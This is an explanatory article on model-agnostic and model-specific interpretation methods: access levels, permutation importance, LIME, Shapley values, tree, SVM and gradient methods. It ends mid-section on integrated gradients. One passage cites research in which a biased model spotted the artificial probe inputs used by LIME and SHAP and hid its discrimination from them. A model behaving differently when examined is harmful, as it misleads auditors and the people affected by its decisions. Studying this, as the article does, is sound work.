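# Model-specific and model-agnostic interpretation methods, and why probes depend on a model's internal parameters

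## What makes an interpretation method model-specific or model-agnostic?

Interpretation methods are techniques for finding out what a trained machine-learning model has learned or why it returned a particular output. Researchers usually sort them into two groups. A model-agnostic method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. An example is shuffling one column of the data and measuring how much the model's error grows. A model-specific method, such as reading the coefficients of a linear regression, also uses something inside the model, such as its parameters or the intermediate numbers it computes, so it usually works on only some kinds of model. Probing, which fits a small classifier to the intermediate numbers inside a neural network, is harder to categorize because "model-specific" has several meanings, and probes fit some better than others.

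### The parts of a model

A *learning algorithm* is a kind of model together with the procedure for training it. Examples include linear regression, random forests (large sets of decision trees that vote on the answer) and neural networks. Training produces *parameters*, such as the coefficients in a linear regression, the split thresholds in a decision tree and the connection weights in a neural network. Because these parameters derive from the training data, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) can trace a prediction back through the learning algorithm to the training examples that influenced it. Two linear regressions that predict flat prices, one trained on sales in Lisbon and the other on sales in Oslo, share a learning algorithm but have different parameters.

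A neural network computes in steps called *layers*. Each layer takes weighted sums of its input numbers x, adds biases, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function σ. Its output is h = σ(Wx + b), where the weights W and biases b are the layer's parameters. The numbers in h, called *activations*, depend on both the input and the parameters, which stay fixed after training.

Language models first split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers). In a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the *residual stream*, and researchers usually attach probes to it. The model uses the last state of the stream to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into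 probabilities for the next token.

A model's *input-output function* is what the model returns for each input, regardless of how it computes the result. If one toy network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies by 3 and then by 2, both return six times the input. But for an input of 1, the intermediate activation is 2 in the first network and 3 in the second, and querying the networks can't reveal this difference.

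Researchers often score a probe by its *AUC* (or AUROC), the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Molnar's definitions

Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning is a standard source for the two definitions. Its chapter *Methods Overview* first separates models that are interpretable by design, such as short decision trees, from post-hoc methods, which are applied after training. Post-hoc methods are either model-agnostic or model-specific. With a model-agnostic method, the user ignores the model's internals and studies how the output changes when the inputs change. With a model-specific method, the user analyses parts of the model, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate one neuron in a network, or by computing a feature's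 Gini importance, a score based on the splits in a random forest.

Model-agnostic methods are attractive because they are flexible. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* for treating models as black-box functions so that users could choose the model and the form of explanation separately. Molnar gives the example of a plot showing how a feature affects predictions on average. The analyst can replace the underlying model and still use the same kind of plot. By contrast, someone who interprets regression coefficients and then switches to a rule-based classifier needs a different technique.

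In an earlier edition of the book, the chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* defines the terms more strictly. Model-specific tools are "limited to specific model classes", while agnostic tools by definition "cannot have access to model internals". The first definition is about how many kinds of model a method covers, and the second is about what the method looks at. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) names these two properties separately: *portability* is the number of models a method covers, and *translucency* is how much it relies on looking inside them. Low translucency usually brings high portability, but probing is an exception.

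Molnar warns against taking the categories too seriously and gives Shapley values as an example. They divide a prediction among the input features, and most people regard them as model-agnostic. For a linear regression, though, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product over the data. Suppose the Lisbon model adds 3,000 euros per square metre, the flat measures 80 square metres and the average flat measures 60. Floor area then accounts for 3,000 × 80 − 3,000 × 60 = 60,000 euros of the prediction. An analyst who never sees the coefficient can get the same figure by swapping in the floor areas of other flats and averaging the change in the predicted price. The labels therefore describe ways of obtaining an explanation, and a model-specific and a model-agnostic method may produce the same one.

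### Levels of access

It helps to ask exactly what a method needs from the model.

| What the user can obtain | What it consists of | A method that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The output for any input the user chooses | Shuffling a feature and measuring the error |
| Output probabilities | A score for each possible output | Comparing the next-token rankings of two language models |
| Gradients | How fast an output score changes as each input number changes | Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a score |
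| Activations | The intermediate numbers for a given input | Probing |
| Weights | The parameters themselves | Reading regression coefficients |

Anyone who has a neural network's weights and knows its architecture can compute everything higher in the table, but the reverse does not hold. A developer could also provide the information in some of the rows in between without the rest, such as activations without gradients.

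Many methods described as model-agnostic need more than a model's final answer. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that explanation methods for classifiers often require a continuous score instead of the final label. Commercial providers vary in whether they supply one. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a technique that compares a language model before and after further training by the tokens each version ranks highest. Because it uses ranks, it works equally well on logits and log-probabilities. It works less well when a provider returns only the top five tokens and the two versions share few or none of them.

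*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyse its outputs, and white-box access as full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. It also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the system but cannot copy its parameters. That would be enough for probing, since a probe takes activations as its input and the auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights that produce them.

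The term "grey-box access" has no settled meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for limited access to internals, such as hidden activations or log-probabilities. *Diff Mining* uses it for access to next-token distributions without any internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to server logs, prompts and records of tool calls, also without internals. An investigator with grey-box access could therefore fit a probe under the first definition but not under the other two. Casper and colleagues list neuron activations among the things grey-box access may include, but their table of techniques excludes from that level every technique that needs weights or activations. Naming the quantity a method needs, such as activations or gradients, is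 more informative than naming the access level.

Outsiders often can't use model-specific methods on the most capable systems. According to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), the most powerful generative models run on their owners' hardware, and outsiders can only query them. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

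### Where the classifications disagree

Most of the methods that are hard to classify as model-specific or model-agnostic are gradient methods. They need a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, so they work on a very wide range of neural networks but not on ordinary decision trees.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, presented a method that finds the smallest part of an image whose removal makes a classifier lose confidence. It looks for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, that minimises

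λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)).

Here Φ(x₀; m) is the original image x₀ after blurring wherever the mask is low, f_c is the classifier's score for class c, and the term with λ penalises unnecessary blurring. The formula uses only the classifier's output, and Fong and Vedaldi call the method model-agnostic. But they find the mask by computing the classifier's gradient over about 300 steps, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists the method as model-specific because it needs that gradient.

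Fong and Vedaldi's position has some merit, because the gradient of an output with respect to an input is a property of the input-output function. In both toy networks above, it is 6. A user could estimate it from queries alone, by changing each value of the mask slightly in turn and recording the score. With the 28 × 28 mask that Fong and Vedaldi used, this would take 785 queries per step and about 235,000 for the whole search. Internal access makes their method practical without changing what it measures. This argument does not apply to every method that uses gradients. For example, Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the activations of a late layer, which can differ between two networks with the same input-output function.

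Most surveys do not count gradient methods as model-agnostic. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) rejects that label for the gradient method SmoothGrad because it works only on differentiable models. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) classifies Integrated Gradients as model-specific. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) offer a middle category, "model class-specific", for methods designed for one family of models. Gradient methods would fit there if differentiable models count as a family.

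Other definitions combine two properties, which models a method applies to and whether it uses their internals. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) says that model-specific tools apply to one specific model because they use its internal structure, as if the second property implied the first. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) says that model-specific methods "are based on the parameters of the individual models", but its example is a tool for graph neural networks, a whole class of models. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) classifies methods by access alone, so a method that its inventors present only for neural networks is still agnostic if it uses nothing specific to them.

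Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers and found that taxonomies sometimes sort the same method into different categories even when the categories are roughly comparable. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, objects more specifically to the distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods, because the leading models keep changing and what counts as model-specific changes with them. He asks how one should classify a method that applies to every known model but not to every possible one. That question has no stable answer if the distinction depends on how many models a method applies to.

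### Three meanings of "model-specific"

Calling a method model-specific can mean three things: the procedure exists only for one kind of model, it needs access to the model's internals, or its fitted result holds only for a single trained model. Separating these meanings resolves much of the disagreement. The surveys disagree about the first two and give little attention to the third, which matters most for probes.

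The table compares regression coefficients and a probe with LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for altered versions of the input.

| | Kinds of model the procedure works on | Access it needs | What the result holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficients | Linear models | Parameters | One trained regression |
| LIME | Any model that accepts altered inputs | Queries, usually with scores | One trained model, near one input |
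| Probe | Any network with activation vectors | Activations | One trained model, at one layer |

Coefficients are model-specific by every criterion. Probing is fairly general, since a researcher can repeat the procedure on neural networks of very different designs, though not on a linear regression, which has no intermediate layers to probe. It requires access to a model's internals, but less than the label "white-box" suggests.

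A LIME explanation of one credit model is no guide to another. This explains LIME's entry in the last column, even though the method has "model-agnostic" in its name. In Søgaard's notation, linear approximation and probing are both functions of the form induce(w, X), which take a model w and a sample of inputs X and return fitted parameters v. Changing w generally changes v.

A fitted probe is tied more closely to its model than a LIME explanation is, because the probe's weights apply to the model's internal activations. LIME's weights apply to features of the input, such as words or image patches, which a second model can also receive. In the toy network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, a probe can detect inputs above 1 by checking whether the middle activation exceeds 2. In the network that multiplies by 3 first, the middle activation exceeds 2 for every input above two-thirds,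 so the same probe is wrong for every input between two-thirds and 1. A linear explanation of the outputs, "six times the input", is correct for both networks.

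## What can be learned from a model's inputs and outputs alone?

A user who can only query a model can find out which inputs affect its output, how strongly and in which direction. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro and colleagues argued that explanations should usually come from this kind of evidence. The main alternative in 2016 was to build only models that people could read, such as short rule lists. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that such models lose too much accuracy on some tasks. For instance, a short list of rules can't cover enough vocabulary to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative.

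A black-box method avoids this restriction and lets the developer tailor the explanation to its users. The paper cites one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked through 29,050. The explanation can also use features the model doesn't use. For example, it can refer to words even if the classifier reads each word as a long vector of numbers.

This freedom makes it easy to compare models that have little in common internally. Ribeiro and colleagues explained how two models classified the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on individual words, and the other was a neural network that took the sentence as a vector. Both explanations gave each word a weight. For the neural network, "not" and "bad" both had positive weights because they made the sentence positive only in combination, which a list of separate weights can't express.

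The paper also acknowledges some difficulties. A flexible model may use the same feature differently from case to case, so explanations of single predictions can conflict. An exact explanation may be legally or ethically required, and an approximation based only on inputs and outputs can't provide one. A user who spots a mistake also has fewer ways to correct a black box than a model with readable parts.

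According to *Methods Overview*, model-agnostic methods all sample data, change it, collect the model's predictions and aggregate them. The methods below differ mainly in what they change.

### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance scores a feature by shuffling its column and measuring how much the model's error grows. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to any model. When the analyst shuffles floor area, each flat keeps its own rooms and address but gets some other flat's size. The importance of feature j is

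VI_j = (1/N) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ^π)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))],

where f is the model, L is the loss, yᵢ is the correct answer for row i, and xᵢ^π is that row with its shuffled value of feature j. The formula needs the correct answers as well as the model's outputs. In a tutorial on German credit data, Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, in *Model Interpretation*, found that shuffling the status of an applicant's bank account multiplied a model's classification error by about 1.18, the largest effect among ten features.

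Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, for a least-squares linear regression with squared loss, a feature's expected permutation importance is 2β_j² times its variance, where β_j is the feature's coefficient. Someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs can therefore recover the size of the coefficient, but not its sign.

Partial dependence shows the direction. The analyst sets the feature to the same value v in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of v:

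PD_j(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v).

For a linear regression, the partial dependence plot for feature x_j is a straight line with slope β_j. For other models, the plot can hide differences between rows because it averages over them. In the function f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 0 and by 3 when x₂ is 1. If half the rows have each value of x₂, the partial dependence plot for x₁ has a slope of 2, which is wrong for every row. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots avoid this by drawing a separate line for each row, and Dandl and colleagues recommend always showing the two plots together.

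### LIME

LIME explains a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a prediction for input x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

G is a set of simple models, usually linear ones. The loss L measures how badly the simple model g imitates the original model f near x, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. In their version, Ω rules out any explanation with more than K words or image patches. The loss is a weighted squared error,

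L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words or patches the copy keeps. D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

To explain how a model classified a film review, the program makes copies of the review with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then selects at most K words and fits a weight to each, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. With 5,000 altered copies, an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for Inception, an image classifier.

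A simple model's explanation of another model is only as good as its imitation of that model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. They suggest estimating how faithful the simple model is and showing the estimate to the user. Such estimates need a baseline. Dandl and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to a credit model's predictions over a whole test set, and the tree matched the model for 271 of 330 applicants, or 82%. They considered this good enough to interpret the tree. But the credit model had labelled 284 of the 330 "good", so always predicting "good" would have matched it 86% of the time.

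### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. In machine learning, the players are features and the payout is the gap between one prediction and a baseline prediction. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest take baseline values. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes.

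The earlier function f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 3 at the input (1, 1). If x₁ changes first, the output rises to 1, and changing x₂ then raises it to 3, so x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 2. If x₂ changes first, the output stays at 0, and x₁ then contributes all 3. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 1.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for dividing the credit in this way. They show that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all of the following properties:

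- **Local accuracy:** the numbers and the baseline output sum to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much in every combination, its value does not fall.

The theorem applies once the analyst has fixed v, and it does not determine which baseline to use. In the example above, with the baseline (0, 1), x₁ receives all 3 and x₂ receives nothing, because x₂ never changes.

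The number of queries needed for an exact calculation grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 20 features has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and analysts usually average v over many background rows instead of using one baseline. With 100 rows, a single explanation would take about 105 million queries. For tree models, TreeSHAP avoids these queries by using the structure of the trees.

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic shortcut, evaluates only a sample of subsets and fits a linear regression to the results, much as LIME does. Each subset S of the M features has the weight

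π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)],

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the regression must match the model exactly at both. In the example, the two weights must add up to 3. The best fit to the remaining subsets, where the model returns 1 for x₁ alone and 0 for x₂ alone, has weights of 2 and 1. These are the Shapley values.

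*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes newer estimators such as PolySHAP, which fits a polynomial instead of a straight line. Like KernelSHAP, PolySHAP gives the exact answer with enough queries to cover every subset, but practical query budgets are often orders of magnitude smaller.

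### Correlated features and unrealistic inputs

All of these methods query the model on unobserved inputs. When features depend on one another, many of those inputs are impossible. For example, shuffling floor area produces one-room flats of 200 square metres. Hooker and Mentch point out that measuring the importance of pregnancy in a model that also uses gender requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's output depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

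To measure how much correlation between features distorts permutation importance, they simulated data from a linear formula with ten features and trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on it. Five features, including x₁ and x₂, had a coefficient of 1. When all ten features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every kind of model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three features with a coefficient of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking was still correct for the linear regressions, because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

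The errors can be far larger on real data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained a linear regression with pairwise interactions on Boston house prices. Ordinary shuffling made ZN, a zoning variable, look like the most important feature, scoring about 220. When they kept the shuffled values realistic, its score fell to 0.72. Shapley values had the same problem. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, the local tax rate had a Shapley value of 448. The calculation included combinations of features for which the model predicted prices as low as −1,000.

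A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, probably because it averages prices from its training data and so can't predict a price outside their range. A method that can be applied to any model is therefore more reliable on some models than on others.

Unrealistic inputs also make it possible to hide a model's bias. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites work by Slack and colleagues in which a biased model produced harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. The model detected the artificial inputs and gave unbiased outputs for them, while still discriminating on real ones.

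Hooker and Mentch recommend several remedies. The analyst can draw new values of a feature from its distribution given the other features, so that a one-room flat gets only plausible sizes, or drop or shuffle the feature and train a new model. In their simulations these approaches ranked the features in the same order, but each needs extra work, and retraining needs more than query access. Retraining also changes what is measured, because the new model has different parameters. The result describes what the learning algorithm can extract from the data without that feature, and the original model may have used the feature quite differently.

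Drawing realistic values also changes what importance means. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct scores for the ten-feature formula and found that the score for x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x₂ rises to 0.9. The coefficient of x₁ is still 1, but the score now counts only the information in x₁ that x₂ doesn't provide. Someone deciding which measurements to stop collecting may prefer this score, but it understates how much the formula uses x₁.

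Their remedy converts each feature to a bell-shaped scale, predicts it from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula, a standard model of dependence, describes the data. Scores depend heavily on the choice of remedy. A second version that uses "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features, left the score for ZN at 54, 75 times the score from the first version.

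### Variation between runs

LIME and KernelSHAP both depend on random draws, so a second run on the same prediction can give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight, but later measurements are less favourable. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then repeatedly explained the fixed model's predictions for 120 people. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats than KernelSHAP. The comparison somewhat favours KernelSHAP because it used 60,000 model evaluations per explanation, while LIME used 5,000.

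*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also reports that SHAP generally ranks features more stably than LIME. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which tests explanations of models that predict how business processes will unfold, found that LIME's stability depended heavily on the type of classifier. SHAP was more consistent but ran out of memory in some settings. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), both methods' stability scores on a neural network were low enough to count as highly unstable. DeepLIFT, which reads the network's layers, scored much higher, and the study left SHAP and LIME out of its main analysis.

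More samples would reduce the noise in LIME, but they would not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be. Suppose LIME explains the function from the Shapley example at (1, 1), using all four combinations of present and absent features. With a very wide neighbourhood, all four count equally and the weights are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. With a very narrow one, the combination with both features absent hardly counts, and the weights approach 3 and 2. Both results are valid because the features interact, so no single linear model fits the function everywhere. Dandl and colleagues treat the width as a setting to tune until the simple model matches the original near the input.

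KernelSHAP's explanations can also vary widely between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026) kept the model and the input fixed and redrew the 100 background rows. In one example, a credit model denies a loan, and the explanation highlights the amount, the applicant's existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A rerun highlights savings, the state of the current account and credit history. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The budget of 1,024 subsets covers every subset of that dataset's ten features, so the background rows probably caused most of the disagreement.

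Explanations were much more stable on two other datasets, where the top-ranked feature stayed the same in 96–97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues also show that the choice of measure can hide instability. Almost no pair of runs looked unstable when judged by the numerical distance between explanations, because features with nearly equal values can swap ranks while that distance barely changes. Confident predictions did not guarantee stable explanations.

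Replacing the random rows with a fixed summary of the data made the runs agree, but their answer often differed from the one based on the full training data. Hwang and colleagues advise running the method several times and reporting the spread. One set of 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days.

### Disagreement between methods

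Different methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitive requirements, so some disagreement would remain even without noise.

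Much of this disagreement arises because the methods calculate different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and fill in missing values in the same way before treating a difference as a fault. Even a single method can give different explanations if these choices change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines this for flood detection from radar images, where the result depends on what replaces the hidden part of the image. *GRANITE* (2026) instead searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

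Even the way a dataset records a feature can change the explanation of a prediction. Patel replaced exact ages with a few representative values before giving them to a frozen model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but for 45–94%, the class stayed the same while the Shapley value of age changed substantially. Some of these changes reflect real differences in the model's output, because its predicted probability could shift without changing the class.

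Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models of different types in cases where both made the same prediction. In 76.8% of these comparisons, at least one of the three most important features differed. An auditor could find sex among the top features of a logistic regression but not of a tree model that reached the same decision. Both explanations can still be correct, because attribution methods measure how a model responds when an applicant's details change, and two models that agree about an applicant can respond differently to those changes. Fisher and colleagues suggest reporting the range of a feature's importance over all models that predict about equally well.

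### What queries can't reveal

A finite set of queries covers only part of a model's input-output function. For example, LIME only deletes words from a text, so it can't show that adding a certain phrase would reverse the classification. More queries, or better-chosen ones, can reduce this problem.

Another limit would remain even with unlimited queries. Two different models can match each other's outputs on every possible input, as the two toy networks that multiply by 2 and 3 in opposite orders do. Any model-agnostic method that queries such a pair gets the same outputs from both, so with the same data and random draws it must produce the same explanation for both.

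Queries also can't detect information that a model stores but that doesn't affect its output. A small network that scores loan applicants might store income in one hidden unit and the applicant's sex, as 0 or 1, in another. Its output is three times the first unit plus zero times the second. Shuffling the column for sex leaves the error unchanged, the partial dependence plot for sex is flat, and LIME and Shapley values both give sex a weight of 0. These results are correct, because the score doesn't depend on sex. But anyone who reads the second unit can recover every applicant's sex, which matters if a developer later reuses the hidden layer in another system.

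## What do model-specific methods read in each kind of model?

Model-specific methods examine the contents of the model itself, so they can find things that queries miss. Those contents vary with the learning algorithm, so a method designed to read one kind of model usually doesn't work on others.

### Coefficients in linear models

A linear regression with M features makes the prediction

ŷ = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_M x_M.

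The coefficient β_j is the amount by which the prediction changes when feature j rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. Someone who has read b and all the coefficients knows the whole input-output function.

Logistic regression uses the same sum to predict the logarithm of the odds. Analysts therefore usually raise e to the power of the coefficient, which gives an odds ratio. *Methods Overview* lists odds ratios as one example of a model-specific method. If a feature's coefficient is 0.7, increasing the feature by one unit roughly doubles the odds. This raises the probability from 50% to 67%, but from 1% to only 2%.

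The size of a coefficient depends on the feature's units. Suppose a model of delivery costs adds 0.5 cents per metre. If the analyst records distance in kilometres and retrains the model, the coefficient becomes 500 cents per kilometre, but every prediction stays the same. Ranking features by their raw coefficients is therefore misleading. Multiplying the coefficient by the feature's value avoids this problem because a distance of three kilometres adds 1,500 cents in either unit. To compare features over a whole dataset, analysts often multiply each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation.

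Random forests and neural networks contain no single number for a feature's effect, because that effect can depend on the other features. An analyst can estimate an average effect with partial dependence, but can't look it up among the parameters.

### Impurity and branches in tree models

A decision tree sends each row of data through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a flat is larger than 70 square metres, until the row reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. At each node, the training algorithm chooses the test that most reduces the mixture of classes. A common measure of that mixture is Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of rows in class k.

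A node with five approved and five rejected loan applicants has an impurity of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.50. A split on income divides them into one group with four approvals and one rejection, and another with one approval and four rejections. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. The impurity importance of income is the sum of these decreases over every node that splits on income, weighted by the share of training rows that reach the node and averaged over the trees. It requires no queries to the model, because the algorithm already calculated the decreases during training. It has no equivalent in a linear regression or a neural network, because neither has nodes that divide the data.

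Impurity importance favours features with many distinct values. At a node with ten rows, a yes-or-no feature offers one possible split, while a feature with ten different values offers nine, and the algorithm keeps the best. If neither feature is related to loan approval, a yes-or-no feature that divides the rows in the node above evenly would still reduce impurity by at least 0.18 in 21% of random arrangements, and the feature with ten values would do so in 36%. A column of random identification numbers can therefore score well. Permutation importance measured on new data would give that column a score near zero.

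Another problem would remain even if all features were yes-or-no. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small trees that score a patient's risk. Model A returns 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so cough matters more in Model B. Suppose a quarter of the patients have each combination of symptoms, and squared error replaces Gini impurity because the output is a number. The importance of cough then falls from 800 in Model A to 625 in Model B, while that of fever rises from 400 to 800. This happens because Model B splits on cough first, and in both trees the lower split gets more credit. Counting how often a tree splits on each feature is no better, and Lundberg and colleagues conclude that neither score is a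 reliable measure of importance.

They recommend Shapley values. For a patient with both symptoms, these values give fever 30 points in both models, and give cough 30 points in the first model and 35 in the second. Their TreeSHAP algorithm calculates Shapley values without going through the subsets of features one by one.

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values from what a tree would predict if only some of a patient's features were known. If a node tests a known feature, the calculation follows the patient's own branch. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that took each one. A direct method repeats this for every subset of known features. TreeSHAP sends all the subsets down the tree together and records what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each branch, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on subset size.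 At each leaf, it uses these proportions to add the leaf's contribution to the Shapley value of each feature on the path.

TreeSHAP cuts the time needed to compute SHAP values from the order of TL2^M to the order of TLD², for T trees with at most L leaves, a maximum depth of D and M features. With 100 features, 2^M is about 10³⁰, while D² for trees of depth 10 is 100. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. The algorithm needs the thresholds, the leaf values and the number of training rows at each node. It sends subsets of features down the trees' branches, so it can't be used on a neural network, which has no branches.

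### Support vectors and kernel weights

A support vector machine is a classifier that keeps some of its training examples and compares new inputs with them. Its score for an input x is

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Training finds the weights αᵢ, most of which are often zero. The examples with non-zero weights are the *support vectors*, and the sign of f(x) determines the class.

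Suppose a model with one feature has training examples at 0 and 1 in the negative class and at 3 and 5 in the positive class. With the simplest kernel, K(xᵢ, x) = xᵢx, the support vectors are the examples at 1 and 3, each with a weight of 0.5. The score is 0.5 × 3x − 0.5 × 1x − 2 = x − 2, so the boundary is at x = 2. Removing the examples at 0 and 5 would not change the score.

An analyst can therefore list the training examples that define the boundary, which are borderline cases rather than typical ones, and see which contribute most to a particular score. When the classes overlap, the largest weights go to examples that lie too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the list can help the analyst find mislabelled data.

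The kernel determines whether the analyst can also read a weight for each feature. With the simple kernel above, the sum reduces to an ordinary linear model with one coefficient per feature. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), doesn't give such coefficients, because each feature affects the score only through the distances between examples. Linear regressions, decision trees and neural networks don't keep individual training examples as parameters, so they have no support vectors.

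### Gradients in neural networks

A single weight in a neural network reveals little, because its effect on the output depends on all the later layers. Gradient methods combine the effects of all the weights for one input. For the layer h = σ(Wx + b), the chain rule gives

∂f/∂x = Wᵀ [σ′(Wx + b) ⊙ ∂f/∂h],

where f is the output score and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Applying this rule from the last layer back to the first is called backpropagation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel of an image. For a linear regression, the gradient is simply the list of coefficients.

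A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output depends entirely on x.

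Their solution, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

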